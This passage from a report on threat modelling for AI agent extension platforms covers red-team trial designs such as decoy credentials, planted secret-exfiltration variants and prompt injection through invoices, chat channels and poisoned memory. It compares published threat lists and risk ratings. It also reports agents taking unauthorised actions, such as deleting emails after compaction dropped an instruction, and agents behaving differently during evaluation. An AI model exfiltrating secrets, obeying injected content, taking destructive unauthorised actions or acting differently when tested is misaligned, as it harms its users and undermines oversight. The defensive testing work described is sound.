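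Magpie's threat model also labels the source of each claim. Of the 36 promised security properties, 27 come from the project's documentation and nine from a maintainer's confirmation. Maintainers can't close a report using a claim that someone has only inferred from the code. This is a good rule, but a documented property may still lack a reliable check. For example, according to Magpie's documentation, an installation pinned to a Git tag stops if the tag no longer points to the approved commit. For the framework itself, the agent makes this comparison by following written instructions, and no code enforces it. Magpie's maintainers state this openly. A register with a column for checks would make such cases easy to find.

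The team also needs rules for when to review the register. Magpie's maintainers revise their model when they add an installation method, change what runs outside the sandbox, or receive a report that they can't classify under the existing model.

### Trials in the configuration customers use

A trial puts a harmless test extension on the platform and has it attempt something the model rules out. *ACaM* (2026), a study of automated threat analysis, has a useful set of designs. It plants flaws in agents to make 14 vulnerable variants, in which a secret goes back to the language model, leaves through a hidden channel, or travels through shared files or a second process. The platform's team could build three test versions of invoice-reader along these lines and run them as follows:

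1. Create a test customer with invented emails and files, and a payments account that can't move money.
2. Put decoy credentials wherever a real key might leak. A decoy opens nothing, but it alerts the team if anybody tries to use it.
3. Put another decoy in the test invoice. The script has to read the invoice, so this shows whether a secret can get out even when the sandbox hides all the others.
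4. Before each trial, write down which check should stop the attempt.
5. Look for the effect itself, such as an alert or a changed file, instead of relying on the agent's report.
6. Switch off that check in an isolated copy of the test environment and repeat the trial. If the attempt still fails, something else stopped it, and the team hasn't tested the check.

Tests of the sandbox should run the script directly, because if they go through the agent, the model may refuse to run it and the team learns nothing about the sandbox. Tests of the model's behaviour need many repetitions. Even if an agent resists all of 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, if 10,000 firms each received one such attack, it would succeed at about 100 of them.

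Results from another configuration may not apply, because a different runtime can expose different tools, load instructions differently or ignore a permission field. In AgentTrap, moving Claude Sonnet from minimal tools to Claude Code nearly doubled the number of attacks it carried out. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) reports that its defences cut the success of attacks hidden in outside content from 75% to 10%, but it tested them in one sandbox with one small model, Llama-3-8b. The bookkeeper's platform has reason to try similar defences, but it shouldn't assume that its own failure rate would be 10%.

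Trial results also go out of date as the system changes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four other countries, recommends testing agents under different models, tools and levels of access, and with and without other agents present. The platform should therefore repeat the relevant trials whenever one of these changes, including after a vendor's automatic update. The guidance also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which is another reason to give more weight to a block by the runtime than to a refusal by the model.

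### Published threat lists

A team that has run out of ideas can turn to a published list. OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintains several. SecureFlag's *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) describes one for language models, one for agents as applications, and one for skills. The team can also use MITRE's ATLAS, which OpenClaw's threat model follows, or MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method for modelling threats to agents.

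| List | Organised by | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | How people direct agents, and how agents use tools and interact | Details of how strangers package, publish and update skills |
| OWASP's list for agentic skills | Risks over a skill's life, from writing to governance | The dishonest supplier, whose document misuses a harmless skill |
| ATLAS | The attacker's aim at each stage, from reconnaissance to impact | Accidents with no attacker, such as Yue's deleted emails |
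| MAESTRO | Seven layers, from the language model to the wider ecosystem | Routes that cross layers, which the team has to trace separately |

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is the closest fit for an extension platform, but it is still at version 0.5. Some of its ten entries, such as poor scanning and a lack of governance, are missing defences rather than threats, so a team has to work out what an attacker would gain from each. The team should also check the advice against real attacks. For example, the sample code for verifying a skill's signature reads a single file, but the hostile text in the Paperclip copies was in a secondary document.

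None of these lists can show a team what its customers could lose. OpenClaw's threat model gives data destruction, reputation damage and financial fraud the same ATLAS identifier, although a firm would need a different defence against each. A list is therefore best used as a second check, after the team has worked through its own diagram and inventory.

### What supports OpenClaw's risk ratings?

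OpenClaw's ATLAS-based model lists 37 threats, of which 6 are rated critical, 16 high, 12 medium and 3 low. Four of the six critical threats are stages of one attack, in which a malicious skill gets in, runs code, persists and steals credentials. Recording that attack as a single threat would have reduced the number of critical threats from six to three without changing the risk.

Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, analysed the same software with MAESTRO and rated at least 11 threats critical. About half of these are storage or configuration problems, such as passwords in unencrypted files and a gateway open to the internet. The two analyses differ even where they cover similar ground:

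| Threat | OpenClaw's rating | Huang's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A skill runs hostile code | Critical | Critical |
| Prompt injection through a chat channel | High | Critical |
| Malicious skills from the registry | Critical | Medium |
| Poisoned memory | Medium | High |

The entries don't match exactly, which may explain some of the differences. For example, Huang rates the installation of a malicious plugin separately, as critical. But neither analysis shows how its author arrived at the ratings. Huang names the source files involved in each threat, which helps a developer find the code but doesn't establish how likely an attack is or whether a defence works. One defence he lists against slow manipulation is compaction, which shortens long conversations. But by Yue's account, compaction removed her instruction not to delete anything.

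Agreement between published lists can be misleading too. Huang leads OWASP's skills project, and that list maps its risks to MAESTRO, so finding the same threat in both does not give a team two independent opinions. *STRIDE-AI* acknowledges that its risk scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and could vary between raters.

For each threat, the bookkeeper's platform can instead record the worst class of action the threat can reach, its route through the authority graph, and the result of the latest trial. Two people can rerun a trial even if they never agree on whether a threat is "high". Threats that can reach an irreversible action by an open route with no tested check should come first.

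### How many threats do teams miss?

Few studies measure completeness, because that requires knowing which threats a team failed to find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams in the car industry, one using STRIDE and the other a variant called eSTRIDE. Neither reported an incorrect threat, so both had perfect precision. But the STRIDE team found only four of the eight high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team found. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measured precision but didn't count missed threats.

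A team can roughly estimate the total number of threats by having two people list them separately. If one finds *a* threats, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Lists of 18 and 15 with an overlap of 10 give an estimate of 27. The two people have found 23 different threats, so about four are missing. The formula assumes that they work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher. For the car study, the formula gives a total of eight, which would mean that the eSTRIDE team had found everything, but the estimate is unreliable with so few threats.

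Threat-modelling methods designed for AI can still miss important threats. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of these methods to a business system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, much like the invoice agent. Nine of OWASP's ten risks for language models applied to the system. One method covered three of the nine, and the other two covered four each. None identified supply-chain vulnerabilities or excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs), which are two of the main risks on an extension platform. The study examined only the parts of one system that used a language model, and it matched threats to categories conservatively, so the methods might do better elsewhere.

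Language models can produce threat models quickly, but the evidence on their completeness is also weak:

- Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting 5G threats into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable.
- *GARAGE* (2026) had models reconstruct attacks on vehicles without access to records of the attack in question. Proprietary models averaged 59 out of 100 and open-weight models 39. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may score higher.
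- *ThreatForest* (2026) used language models both to write attack trees and to rate them. A judge from another model family gave ratings within one level of the originals 97.6% of the time. But the paper acknowledges that a model can share the blind spots of the model it is rating, and it didn't measure how often its system invented threats.

A language model is still useful as an extra reader, because finding a real threat may help a lot and the team can dismiss an invented one in a few minutes. The team should give the model the diagram but not its own list of threats, so that the two lists are as independent as possible. A person then has to check whether each suggested threat has a real attack path.

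### Government guidance

Governments now recommend threat modelling for agents, though in general terms. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with Australia and other partners. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners advise organisations to use current threat lists, such as OWASP's and ATLAS, and to base their test scenarios on the threat model.

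The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote that guidance and has also published its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises considering how someone could misuse or manipulate the system, or make it behave unexpectedly. The magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC added interim practical advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

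NIST is involved less directly. The joint guidance refers readers to NIST's general work on zero trust, an approach in which a system verifies every request, including those from inside the network. NIST also hosts slides on agent security by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, but these are OWASP's advice, not a NIST standard.

The joint guidance sets a stricter limit than any of these methods, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of its examples is a procurement agent that approves fraudulent payments after an attacker compromises a minor tool. The guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which seems meant for organisations that exceed this limit. Paying suppliers is hard to describe as low-risk. To follow the advice more closely, the bookkeeper's platform could have pay-run prepare the payments and leave her to send them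 from her bank's own website.
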